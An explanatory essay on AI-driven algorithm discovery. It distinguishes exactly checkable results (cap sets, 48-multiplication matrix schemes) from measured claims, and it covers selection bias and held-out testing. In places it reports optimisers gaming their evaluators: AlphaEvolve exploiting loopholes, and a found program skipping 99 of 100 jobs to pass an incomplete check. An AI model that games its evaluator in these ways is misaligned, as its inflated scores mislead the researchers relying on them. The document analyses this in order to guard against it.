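# Exactly checkable and empirically measured claims in AI-driven algorithm discovery

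## What an AI optimiser reports, and what would make the report true

In AI-driven algorithm discovery, an AI system searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions by writing programs, running them and keeping the ones that score well. Google DeepMind built two of the best-known systems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) introduced its successor. Their results range from record-breaking sets of points to the rule that assigns jobs to Google's machines. Anyone with a laptop can confirm some of these results, but others rest on measurements that nobody outside Google can repeat.

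### The search loop

A person begins by writing two pieces of code. One is a starting program, which can be trivial. The other is the evaluator, the program that runs a candidate and returns its score. From there the optimiser (the AI system together with its search loop) repeats four steps:

1. A language model edits a program. FunSearch puts two earlier programs into the model's prompt, the better one last, and has the model write the next version. AlphaEvolve's prompts hold more, including past scores and sometimes relevant papers, and the model usually replies with passages of old code and their replacements.
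2. The evaluator runs the edited program and returns one or more numbers.
3. The optimiser stores the program and its score in a database. FunSearch first throws out programs that overrun their time or memory limits or produce invalid output.
4. High scorers go into the prompts for the next round. To avoid settling too early on one idea, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, periodically empties the worse half of them, and restarts each from a top program of a surviving population.

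*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a graph problem. The goal is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible by edges, without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four edges. A candidate is a program that outputs a graph on these points. The evaluator runs the program, counts the graph's edges and lowers the score for any forbidden shape.

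FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model for the published results. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, but evaluating each one can take around 100 hours of computing time. At that volume, the evaluator does the filtering, and any praise the language model writes for its own program is disregarded. The optimiser therefore reports only that a particular program got a particular score from a particular evaluator. Whether that is a discovery depends on what the evaluator computes, and Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in some evaluators instead of solving the problem.

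### Two reports from one paper

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Strassen's 1969 algorithm, applied twice, needs 49. They also report that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Suppose a reader without access to Google's internal systems wants to check both claims.

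The first claim is easy to check. DeepMind posted the multiplication scheme in a public notebook as lists of coefficients. A reader can expand the 48 products, add them up as the scheme prescribes, and compare the result with the textbook definition of a matrix product. The search rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so the arithmetic is exact and every correct check gives the same answer.

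Readers have to take Google's word for the second claim. Novikov and colleagues print the scheduling rule, a few lines of Python that anyone can run on their own jobs, but the 0.7% comes from Google's machines. DeepMind tested the rule in a simulator fed with past workloads, then on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google measured again after rolling it out. The simulator, the workloads and the measurements are all private, and the paper gives no time span or margin of error with the figure. None of this suggests that the number is wrong, and Google had good reason to get it right before changing how its whole fleet runs.

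### The four parts of an improvement claim

"We found a better algorithm" bundles together four statements. The object is valid, meaning that it does what the problem requires. Its score is as stated. The score beats the best earlier result, or at least the baseline, the existing method against which the finders state their improvement. And the gain holds where somebody will use it. The two AlphaEvolve reports come apart along these lines:

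| | 48 multiplications | 0.7% of computing resources |
|---|---|---|
| The object is valid | Anyone can expand the scheme and see | Holds by design: the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job |
| The score is as stated | Anyone can count the products | Rests on a private simulator and private measurements |
| It beats the best earlier result | Needs knowledge of the literature | Google compared it with the rule it was then using, on its own data |
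| The gain holds in use | Depends on the kind of numbers, the hardware and the rounding error | Google measured it in use, and only Google can repeat the measurement |

An exact check on the matrix scheme settles the first two rows but not the third. Novikov and colleagues add in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that these lack the required form and do not extend to larger matrices by repeated application. Earlier work had also reached 47 multiplications for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. Google DeepMind (2025) accordingly announced an improvement on the best known method "in this setting". These qualifications affect whether the result is a record, but they are not visible in the coefficients, so a reader who has verified the 48 multiplications can still need a specialist to judge whether the result is a "first".

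Sometimes a proof closes the gap. In the graph problem, take any point, its neighbours, and their neighbours in turn. Since the graph has no triangles and no four-edge loops, all of these are different points, so there are at most 50 of them. Write d(u) for the number of edges at point u. The observation then becomes

1 + (sum of d(u) over the neighbours u of a point) ≤ 50.

Adding this up over all 50 points gives 50 + Σ d(u)² ≤ 2,500. The average of d(u)² is therefore at most 49, the average of d(u) is at most 7, and the graph has at most 50 × 7 / 2 = 175 edges. The Hoffman–Singleton graph has exactly 175. Anyone who presents it can claim the best possible result without reading earlier papers, because none can contain a better one. Optimisers mostly work on problems where no such bound is known. For example, the least number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices is unknown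 even for 3×3 matrices.

The matrix result was at first weakest on the fourth row. Multiplying two complex numbers ordinarily takes three or four real multiplications, so switching from 49 real products to 48 complex ones could easily increase the work for someone with real matrices. The following month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) removed this obstacle by transforming the complex scheme into one that uses only rational coefficients and works over any number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. Accuracy also matters, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) aims to improve it while keeping the 48 multiplications. The scheduling claim is arguably stronger than the matrix result on this row, since Google measured the gain where it uses the rule.

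Li (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*. Li argues that when an agent produces an algorithm or a proof, the evidence supports the claim that the candidate satisfies the stated formal, programmatic or benchmark constraints, but does not automatically support broader empirical claims. That seems right, but Li lists proof checkers and benchmarks together, and they support different kinds of statement, because a benchmark timing varies from run to run and a proof checker's verdict on a given proof does not.

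An **exactly checkable claim** follows logically once a finite check succeeds on either a formal proof or a **certificate**, a finite object published with the claim that lets anyone check it by computation. A **measured claim** is about a quantity, such as running time or loss (the error that training tries to reduce), that somebody has estimated from a sample of runs or inputs. Another sample would give a different estimate, and the people who care about the claim usually care about inputs that nobody has run yet. An optimiser also introduces selection bias because it reports the highest of many noisy scores, which tends to overstate the true value.

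One system's results can lead to both kinds of claim. FunSearch found a set of 512 eight-dimensional vectors with a property that a computer can test outright, so the claim that such a set exists is exactly checkable. It also found rules for online bin packing, the task of fitting items into bins as they arrive. The claim that those rules will beat the usual ones on new items drawn from a given distribution is a measured claim.

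### Certifying algorithms

A reader can check in seconds a result that a large computing system needed a long search to find. In the graph problem, there are more than 10^368 ways to draw edges among 50 labelled points. To check any one of them, a program goes through the 1,225 pairs of points and confirms that joined pairs have no neighbour in common and that other pairs have at most one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose FunSearch's problems because they are "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve".

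Computer scientists were designing algorithms around the same asymmetry well before language models. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns every output with a witness, an easily checked proof that that particular output is correct. A separate program, the checker, takes the input, output and witness, and accepts or rejects.

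Their simplest numerical example is the greatest common divisor. Given 1,071 and 462, an ordinary program returns only 21, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns the numbers −3 and 7. The user checks that 21 divides both inputs and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The user can therefore verify the answer without knowing how the program works.

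Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, came to the principle through a bug. Their software library LEDA included a program to test whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing edges. The program implemented a well-known algorithm with a correct proof. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing, with no crossings, of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. They took some days to find the mistake. Afterwards they rebuilt the program to justify its answer with either a planar layout of the graph or a subgraph of a type that no planar graph can contain.

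Checkers can be much shorter than the programs they check, which makes them easier to get right. LEDA's program for maximum matchings (the largest set of edges in a graph with no shared endpoints) is 280 lines long, and its checker is 26. The method is reliable only under two conditions. First, the checker must test the whole requirement. A checker for a sorting program must confirm both that the output is in order and that it has the same elements as the input, since a program that returned the same sorted list every time would pass a test of order alone. Second, the user must understand why the witness proves the answer. McConnell and colleagues reject a complete record of the program's computation as a witness, because accepting it would require a proof that the program is correct. A log of an optimiser's scores fails for the same reason, since it shows only what the evaluator returned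 and the reader would still have to trust the evaluator.

An optimiser like AlphaEvolve is not a certifying algorithm in the strict sense, since it does not guarantee that it will find anything. Its best results do have the same form as a certifying algorithm's, because when the task is to find an object, the object serves as its own witness. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes FunSearch as generating potential witnesses, which a test then checks for the desired property. A witness shows only that one output is correct for one input, so the −3 and 7 above are no help with any other pair of numbers. That is enough when the goal is to find a set of vectors, since the set is the whole result. A sorting routine, however, has to work on every list, and checking one of its outputs does not show that it does.

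### Who has to be trusted

McConnell and colleagues point out that certification lets a user accept answers from an untrusted remote server, or from a program whose source code is secret. A language model is a rather extreme case of both. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that FunSearch's 512-vector set gives us a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning rather than observation, even though an opaque model found the set. The term is debatable because a computer does the checking and computers sometimes fail, but readers can choose the computer and write their own checker without relying on DeepMind.

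In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, advised taking AlphaEvolve's reported results "with a grain of salt" until a broader community had tested the system. That is sound advice for claims about how useful AlphaEvolve is, or about the 0.7%, but readers could check the validity of the 48-multiplication scheme without access to AlphaEvolve because the coefficients were already public.

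However, a certificate does not show where an object came from. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which describes a new implementation of FunSearch, warns that any model trained after the original publication may have seen the record-breaking program. If such a model produces 512 vectors, the check proves that the set is valid but does not show whether the model discovered it or remembered it.

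All of this holds only for a reader who has the certificate. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the code for an attention computation, a central operation in language models, and Novikov and colleagues state that human experts confirmed the final version to be correct for all possible inputs. A published proof could establish this logical claim for everyone, but they publish neither the rewritten code nor the experts' argument. The question may well be settled for Google's engineers, but an outside reader has to take the claim on trust, as with the 0.7%.

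## What selecting the best of many candidates does to a score

An optimiser that times 1,000 candidate programs and reports the fastest will usually report an improvement, even if none of them is faster than the baseline. This selection bias can occur without any bug or bad faith, and a short calculation gives its size.

### A thousand candidates, none of them better

Write each candidate's score, meaning its measured gain over the baseline, as

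x = θ + ε,

where θ is the true gain and ε is measurement noise. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently for each candidate. Each score is then unbiased. If somebody picked a candidate in advance and measured it many times, the scores would average out to θ.

Picking the candidate after seeing the scores is different. Let θ = 0 for every candidate, so that the best score is simply the largest of n noise values. Its expected value is c(n) × σ, where

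c(n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. One candidate scores z, the other n − 1 score less, and any of the n can be the winner. For n = 1,000 the integral gives c = 3.24. If σ is 0.2%, the winner will show an average gain of 0.65% even when every candidate's true gain is zero.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate but don't eliminate it. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's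 Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a simulation error.

A simple upper bound avoids the integral. For any s > 0,

exp(s · E[max x]) ≤ E[exp(s · max x)] ≤ Σ E[exp(s · xᵢ)] = n · exp(s²σ²/2).

The first step uses the convexity of the exponential function, and the second holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[max x] ≤ (ln n)/s + sσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). The bound holds even when the scores are not independent (Nobel, 2023, *Gaussian Extreme Values*).

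It is a poor estimate, though. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) compared it with the integral and urged people to stop using it as an approximation unless n is "fantastically large".

| Candidates | Expected best score | With σ = 0.2% | Bound √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.17% | 1.48σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 0.45% | 2.80σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.65% | 3.72σ |
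| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 0.77% | 4.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 0.97% | 5.26σ |

The overstatement grows very slowly with n, so a reader who knows σ needs only a rough count of the candidates to estimate it. With σ = 0.2%, a reported gain of 0.6% from a thousand candidates is no evidence of a real improvement, while a gain of 3% is far more than normally distributed noise could produce in any feasible search.

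### Correcting the winner's score

Usually some candidates really are better than others. Suppose the true gains also follow a normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation τ, independently of the noise. Let r = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The covariance between θ − rx and x is then τ² − r(τ² + σ²) = 0. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so learning x does not change the expected value of θ − rx, which is zero. Therefore

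E[θ | x] = τ²/(τ² + σ²) × x.

The formula also applies to the winner, because the other candidates' scores determine whether it wins but add no information about its true gain once x is known. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind.

If σ = 0.2% and τ = 0.1%, then r = 0.2. The best of 1,000 candidates will score about 0.72% on average, and its expected true gain is 0.14%. With sixteen times the computing budget, the team could test more candidates, or it could run each candidate sixteen times and average the results, which would cut σ to 0.05%.

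| Search | Expected reported gain | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, one run each | 0.72% | 0.14% |
| 16,000 candidates, one run each | 0.89% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 candidates, sixteen runs each | 0.36% | 0.29% |

Repeating the runs doubles the true gain but halves the reported gain. With the same budget, a team would therefore repeat the runs if it wanted a good program, but not if it wanted an impressive number.

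The correction requires τ, which the team can estimate by subtraction. The variance of all the candidates' scores is τ² + σ², and repeated runs of a single program give σ². Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites. They also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions and compared the winner's measured advantage over the average rewrite with its real one. The normal model predicted the ratio of the two with an average error of 0.064. When the selection used only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage was real.

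Their data also suggest that assuming an average true gain of zero is too optimistic. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of later ones improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If the average true gain is μ, the corrected estimate becomes μ + r(x − μ), which is positive only when x exceeds −μσ²/τ². With the numbers above and μ = −0.1%, a change would be worth keeping only if its measured gain exceeded 0.4%. The correction makes reported gains more accurate, but there is little evidence so far that it improves the search. When Hu and Tang tried a calibrated threshold in complete runs with 16 questions, the results were 2.1 points worse than with the plain rule of keeping whatever scores higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

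### Exact checks, sound and unsound

Selecting the best of many candidates does not affect an exactly checkable claim, provided that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid object. The check has no noise, so σ = 0 and r = 1. An object that passes is valid whether it was the first candidate or the billionth. More attempts require more computation, but nobody needs to know how many sets of vectors FunSearch rejected to confirm that the set of 512 it found is valid.

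A score can be the same on every run and still be noisy. When a claim is about questions in general, a program that always answers 13 of the same 16 questions correctly has a score that depends on which 16 were chosen. Hu and Tang used deterministic scoring rules, but their loops still ended with scores 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when they reused 16 questions throughout, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

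An unsound checker has a different problem. Suppose it accepts each invalid candidate with probability p = 0.0001, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false acceptance among 10,000 invalid candidates is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts each invalid candidate with probability p = 1 in 10,000. A test on 1,000 invalid candidates would have a 90% chance of showing no failures. Among a million candidates, roughly the number FunSearch sampled, the expected number of false acceptances is 100. If only one candidate in a million is valid, about 99% of the accepted ones are invalid. To reduce the chance of any false acceptance among 10,000 candidates to 1%, p would have to be about one in a million.

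An invalid candidate that is wrongly accepted is also likely to win, because it avoids a constraint that limits the others' scores. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran one search strategy forty times on a scheduling task. Two runs found a program that skipped 99 of 100 jobs, passed an incomplete validity check and scored about four times higher than any earlier result.

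### When the search learns from the score

The 63% figure applies to independent candidates, but candidates in a search like AlphaEvolve's are not independent. Once the evaluator accepts an invalid program with a high score, the language model writes variations on it, and many of these will have the same flaw. If half of them do, the false acceptance rate among the program's descendants rises from one in 10,000 to one in two. The search can also approach a flaw gradually. If the evaluator accepts small violations of a constraint, and slightly larger violations earn slightly higher scores, selection will push candidates towards the largest violation it accepts.

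Learning from noisy scores causes a similar problem. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on machine-learning competitions in which contestants predict hidden yes/no labels and a public leaderboard shows their accuracy. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the best random set would score about 52.6%. By a normal approximation, the majority vote would score about 61%. Its accuracy on any other labels would still be 50%, because the attacker knows nothing about the problem.

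With n labels, picking the best of k independent guesses inflates the score by an amount that grows like √(ln k / n). Combining the guesses makes the inflation grow like √(k / n), which is much faster. An optimiser that merges pieces of high-scoring programs could inflate scores in a similar way without anyone intending it, though presumably less efficiently than a deliberate attack.

### Held-out data and its reuse

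The standard remedy is to measure the winner again on held-out data, which are inputs the search has never used. The new score is x′ = θ + ε′, and because ε′ had no influence on which candidate won, the expected value of x′ is θ. In the example with no real improvement, the new score is zero on average, instead of 0.65%. DeepMind tested its scheduling rule in this way, on workloads that the search had not used.

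The second measurement is also noisy. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains under study, and they estimate that distinguishing a gain of a few points from noise would take a few hundred questions. Held-out data also cannot correct the score if its inputs differ from those people will meet in practice.

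Held-out data fully removes selection bias only the first time it is used. If a team tests 20 equally good finalists on it and reports the best, the reported score again has a selection bias of 1.87σ, or 0.37% in the running example. This bias is manageable if the team fixes the list of finalists in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, guarantees with 95% probability that one program's accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions is within 1.4 points of its true accuracy. For 1,000 programs at once, the margin widens only to 2.3 points.

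The guarantee fails when earlier held-out results influence which candidates come next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was above 63% on the held-out records, but its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each attribute on the held-out data before using it was enough to produce this gap.

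Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity to check, and the program compares its average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, the program returns only the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

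Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method that reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. It protects less well against contestants with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a data requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An optimiser that keeps several separate populations of programs looks rather like a contestant with several accounts.

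Blum and Hardt also examined a real competition on the Kaggle platform, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. They suggest that people who consult a leaderboard only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder. This is somewhat reassuring about human contestants, but less so about optimisers that feed many scores back into the search. Hu and Tang's experiments are closer to that second case. In their loops with 16 reused questions, on a set of bank customers' queries, the reported score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

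### Where the normal, independent model fails

Candidates that descend from the same program tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated. A thousand near-copies offer fewer chances for a lucky score than a thousand unrelated programs, so 3.24σ is too high for them. Correlation can also hide an error. If a team measured the baseline only once and it happened to run 0.2% slow, every candidate looks 0.2% better than it is. Rerunning only the candidates will not reveal this, so the team has to rerun the baseline too.

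The assumption of a normal distribution matters most in the tails, where the best scores come from. With normal noise, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the expected best score by half. If the probability of an error larger than x instead falls off like 1/x³, the same increase in candidates multiplies the expected best score by about ten. True gains can also have heavy tails. Hu and Tang found occasional catastrophic rewrites, and the normal formula made the scores look more reliable than they were. Trading strategies selected on past prices have the same problem, and *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) corrects a standard measure of investment performance for both selection and non-normality.

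Noise can also differ between candidates. A program with erratic running times is more likely to get an exceptional score than a steady one, so a search that keeps the best single timing tends to favour erratic programs. The correction then needs a separate σ for each score, and estimating these requires repeated runs of more candidates than just the winner.

Finally, n has to include everything the team tried, including whole searches it discarded. Oved and colleagues compared three search strategies on a task of planning data transfers between cloud regions. The strategy with the worst average score on a single run ranked first when each strategy could keep the best of forty runs. Scoring on this task is deterministic, so the best of forty is a real score on those inputs. But a team that ran its own strategy forty times and a rival's once would be crediting its strategy with any gain from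 the extra runs.

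## Finite objects checked by exact computation: cap sets and matrix multiplication

FunSearch's best-known mathematical result is a list of 512 points, and AlphaEvolve's is a list of 48 products. A short program can check either one exactly. Most disagreement about these results has been over what people can conclude from the successful checks.

### Checking 512 points

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic wraps around at 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. In n dimensions, this space is written F₃ⁿ and has 3ⁿ points. Three different points x, y and z lie on a line exactly when x + y + z = 0, which happens when their digits in each coordinate are all the same or all different. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11.

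In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, and the largest cap set found before FunSearch had 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had the language model write a function that gives every point a priority, rather than a list of points. A fixed routine then went through the points in order of priority, adding each one unless it completed a line. The best function produced a cap set of 512 points.

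To check the list, a program first confirms that it contains 512 different points of eight digits each. These form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. For each pair, the program computes the one point that would complete a line. In each position where the two points have the same digit, the third has it too, and where they differ, the third has the remaining digit. For example, 00221210 completes the line through 01201120 and 02211000. If none of the completing points is in the list, the list is a cap set. The check takes a fraction of a second.

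A cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions proves that the maximum size is at least 512, but not that it is exactly 512. Mathematicians know the maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. Splitting a space by its last coordinate gives three slices, each with one fewer dimension. Each slice of a cap set is itself a cap set, so the maximum can at most triple with each new dimension. It is therefore at most 336 in seven dimensions and 1,008 in eight. Better upper bounds exist, but none is as low as 512.

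### From one finite object to every dimension

The cap set problem is mainly about how fast the size of the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. If r(n) is that size in n dimensions, then r(n)^(1/n) approaches a constant as n increases, and nobody knows its value.

Products of cap sets give lower bounds on this constant. The product of two cap sets A and B consists of every point whose first coordinates come from A and whose remaining coordinates come from B. If three points of the product add up to zero, so do their A parts and their B parts. Because A and B are cap sets, the three A parts must be equal and so must the three B parts, so the product is also a cap set. Multiplying a cap set of s points in n dimensions by itself until there are k copies gives a cap set of s^k points in kn dimensions, so the constant is at least s^(1/n).

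FunSearch's 512 points give 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181 by this method, which is worse than the 2.196 from the older set of 112 points in six dimensions. They also don't give records in slightly higher dimensions. For example, multiplying them by the four-point set in the plane gives 2,048 points in ten dimensions, where *The Endless Exam* (2026) lists a published construction with 2,432.

The improved growth bound came from a different object that FunSearch found, called an admissible set. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, give a construction that shows in miniature how these work. Start with any cap set A of s points in n dimensions, shifted so that it does not contain the zero point. Build two cap sets in 2n dimensions, each with s² points:

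- A₁ contains every point (x, y) with x and y in A.
- A₂ contains every point (x + y, x − y) with x and y in A.

Neither A₁ nor A₂ contains zero, and a point of A₁ and a point of A₂ never add up to zero. If (a, b) + (x + y, x − y) were zero, the first half would give a + x + y = 0, so a = x = y because A is a cap set. The second half would then give b = 0, but A does not contain zero.

Each of the three words 022, 102 and 110 defines a product in which 0 stands for the single zero point, 1 for A₁ and 2 for A₂. The union of the three products is a cap set in 6n dimensions. Suppose three of its points add up to zero. If two come from the word 022 and one from another word, the first position contains zero twice and a nonzero point once, which cannot add up to zero. The same argument applies when two points come from 102 or 110, using the position of that word's 0. If the points come from three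 different words, the middle position contains a point of A₂, zero and a point of A₁, which cannot add up to zero. All three points must therefore come from the same word, which is impossible because a single product is already known to be a cap set.

An admissible set is a set of words written in the digits 0, 1 and 2. Any three of its words, not all the same, must have a position where their digits are 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 or 0, 1, 2 in some order. Replacing the digits with suitable cap sets then always gives a cap set, by a theorem that goes back to Yves Edel's 2004 work. Tyrrell's *New lower bounds for cap sets* (2022) developed the method and used it to raise the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets to 2.2180.

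FunSearch's admissible set has 237,984 words of length 24, each with seven 0s. The standard building blocks are three cap sets in six dimensions, with 12 points for the digit 0 and 112 points for each of the others. Grouping them in fours, with the four words 0222, 1022, 1102 and 1110 for the digit 0, gives building blocks in 24 dimensions. There, 0 stands for 4 × 12 × 112³ points, and 1 and 2 stand for 112⁴ points each. The result is a cap set in 24 × 24 = 576 dimensions with

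237,984 × (4 × 12 × 112³)⁷ × (112⁴)¹⁷

points. Its 576th root is 2.2202, which was the new bound.

The claim covers infinitely many dimensions but is still exactly checkable, because a finite check and a proved theorem together imply it. The finite check is much larger than the one for 512 points. The 237,984 words form about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ triples, so a program that tested a billion per second would need 26 days. A faster program can rule out most triples early or use symmetries of the set, but its author has more code and reasoning to get right.

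The same rules limit how far the method can go. Two copies of one word and one copy of another must have a position that reads 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, so no two words can have their 0s in exactly the same places. The product sizes for all possible placements of 0s in words of length m add up to (12 + 112)^m. The growth bound from these building blocks therefore cannot exceed 124^(1/6) ≈ 2.233, the limit given in Tyrrell's paper. FunSearch also found a list of 3,003 words of length 15 with five 0s each, one for every possible placement, so no list of such words can be longer. The list of 237,984 words covers 69% of the possible placements.

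### The present record and the size of an improvement

| Year | Growth constant is at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn |
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel |
| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell, with a program that solves logical constraints |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | *X-evolve* |
| 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu (preprint) |

The earlier entries follow the history in *The cap set constant*, an online reference page. *X-evolve* (2025), which also used language models to guide its search, found 1,270,863 admissible words of length 27. It calls FunSearch's improvement from 2.2180 to 2.2202 the largest in 20 years. Hametner and Tyrrell still gave 2.2203 as the record in June 2026.

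Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, then claimed a bound of 2.2292, an increase about four times as large as FunSearch's. Lu credits Naslund with announcing 2.22175 in the meantime. Lu's construction adds 1,000 dimensions at each level, and its basic component is derived from FunSearch's 512 points. Deleting one coordinate makes some of these points coincide, and the 160 places where two points coincide form the core of the new building blocks. Lu did not need access to FunSearch because the points were public.

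Lu's bound also depends on a finite enumeration and exact comparisons of whole numbers, but accepting it requires more trust than accepting FunSearch's did. FunSearch used Edel's theorem, which had been in the literature for almost twenty years, whereas the theorem that connects Lu's computation to cap sets is new and intricate. Rerunning the computation does not check that theorem. The theorem appears in a preprint by an independent researcher, so 2.2203 is the safer figure until other mathematicians have worked through the proof.

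A new record can also be correct and of no practical interest. Hametner and Tyrrell's construction uses r words instead of three and gives r × s^(2r−2) points, compared with s^(2r) for the ordinary product in the same dimension. The first number is larger whenever r > s², so the construction can improve on every finite cap set. They calculate that applying it to the bound of 2.2203 would improve the 452nd decimal place.

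FunSearch's improvement was much larger than that, but it was far from a solution to the cap set problem. Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved the best upper bound on the growth constant, about 2.755, and FunSearch reduced the gap between the lower and upper bounds from 0.537 to 0.535. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) incorrectly states that FunSearch solved the open problem.

### Matrix multiplication as a list of products

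The schoolbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications. Strassen's 1969 scheme uses seven:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The top left entry of the result is c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. Multiplying out the brackets gives

a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
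+ a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
− a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
+ a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂.

Everything cancels except a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which is the textbook formula for c₁₁. The other three entries are c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆, and they reduce to their textbook formulas in the same way.

For larger matrices it helps to number the entries of each matrix and store only the coefficients. In the r-th product, let uᵣ(i) be the coefficient of the i-th entry of A and vᵣ(j) the coefficient of the j-th entry of B. Let wᵣ(k) be the coefficient with which the product enters the k-th entry of the result. The scheme is correct exactly when

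Σᵣ uᵣ(i) vᵣ(j) wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for every i, j and k. Here T(i, j, k) is 1 if the textbook formula for the k-th entry of the result contains the i-th entry of A times the j-th entry of B, and 0 otherwise.

The three-dimensional array T is the matrix multiplication tensor. Each product contributes a rank-one tensor, which is an array of the form u(i)v(j)w(k), and the smallest number of these that add up to T is its **tensor rank**. For 2×2 matrices there are 4³ = 64 equations with seven terms each. For 4×4 matrices there are 16³ = 4,096 equations, each with 48 terms in AlphaEvolve's scheme. The right-hand side is 1 in 64 of these equations and 0 in the other 4,032.

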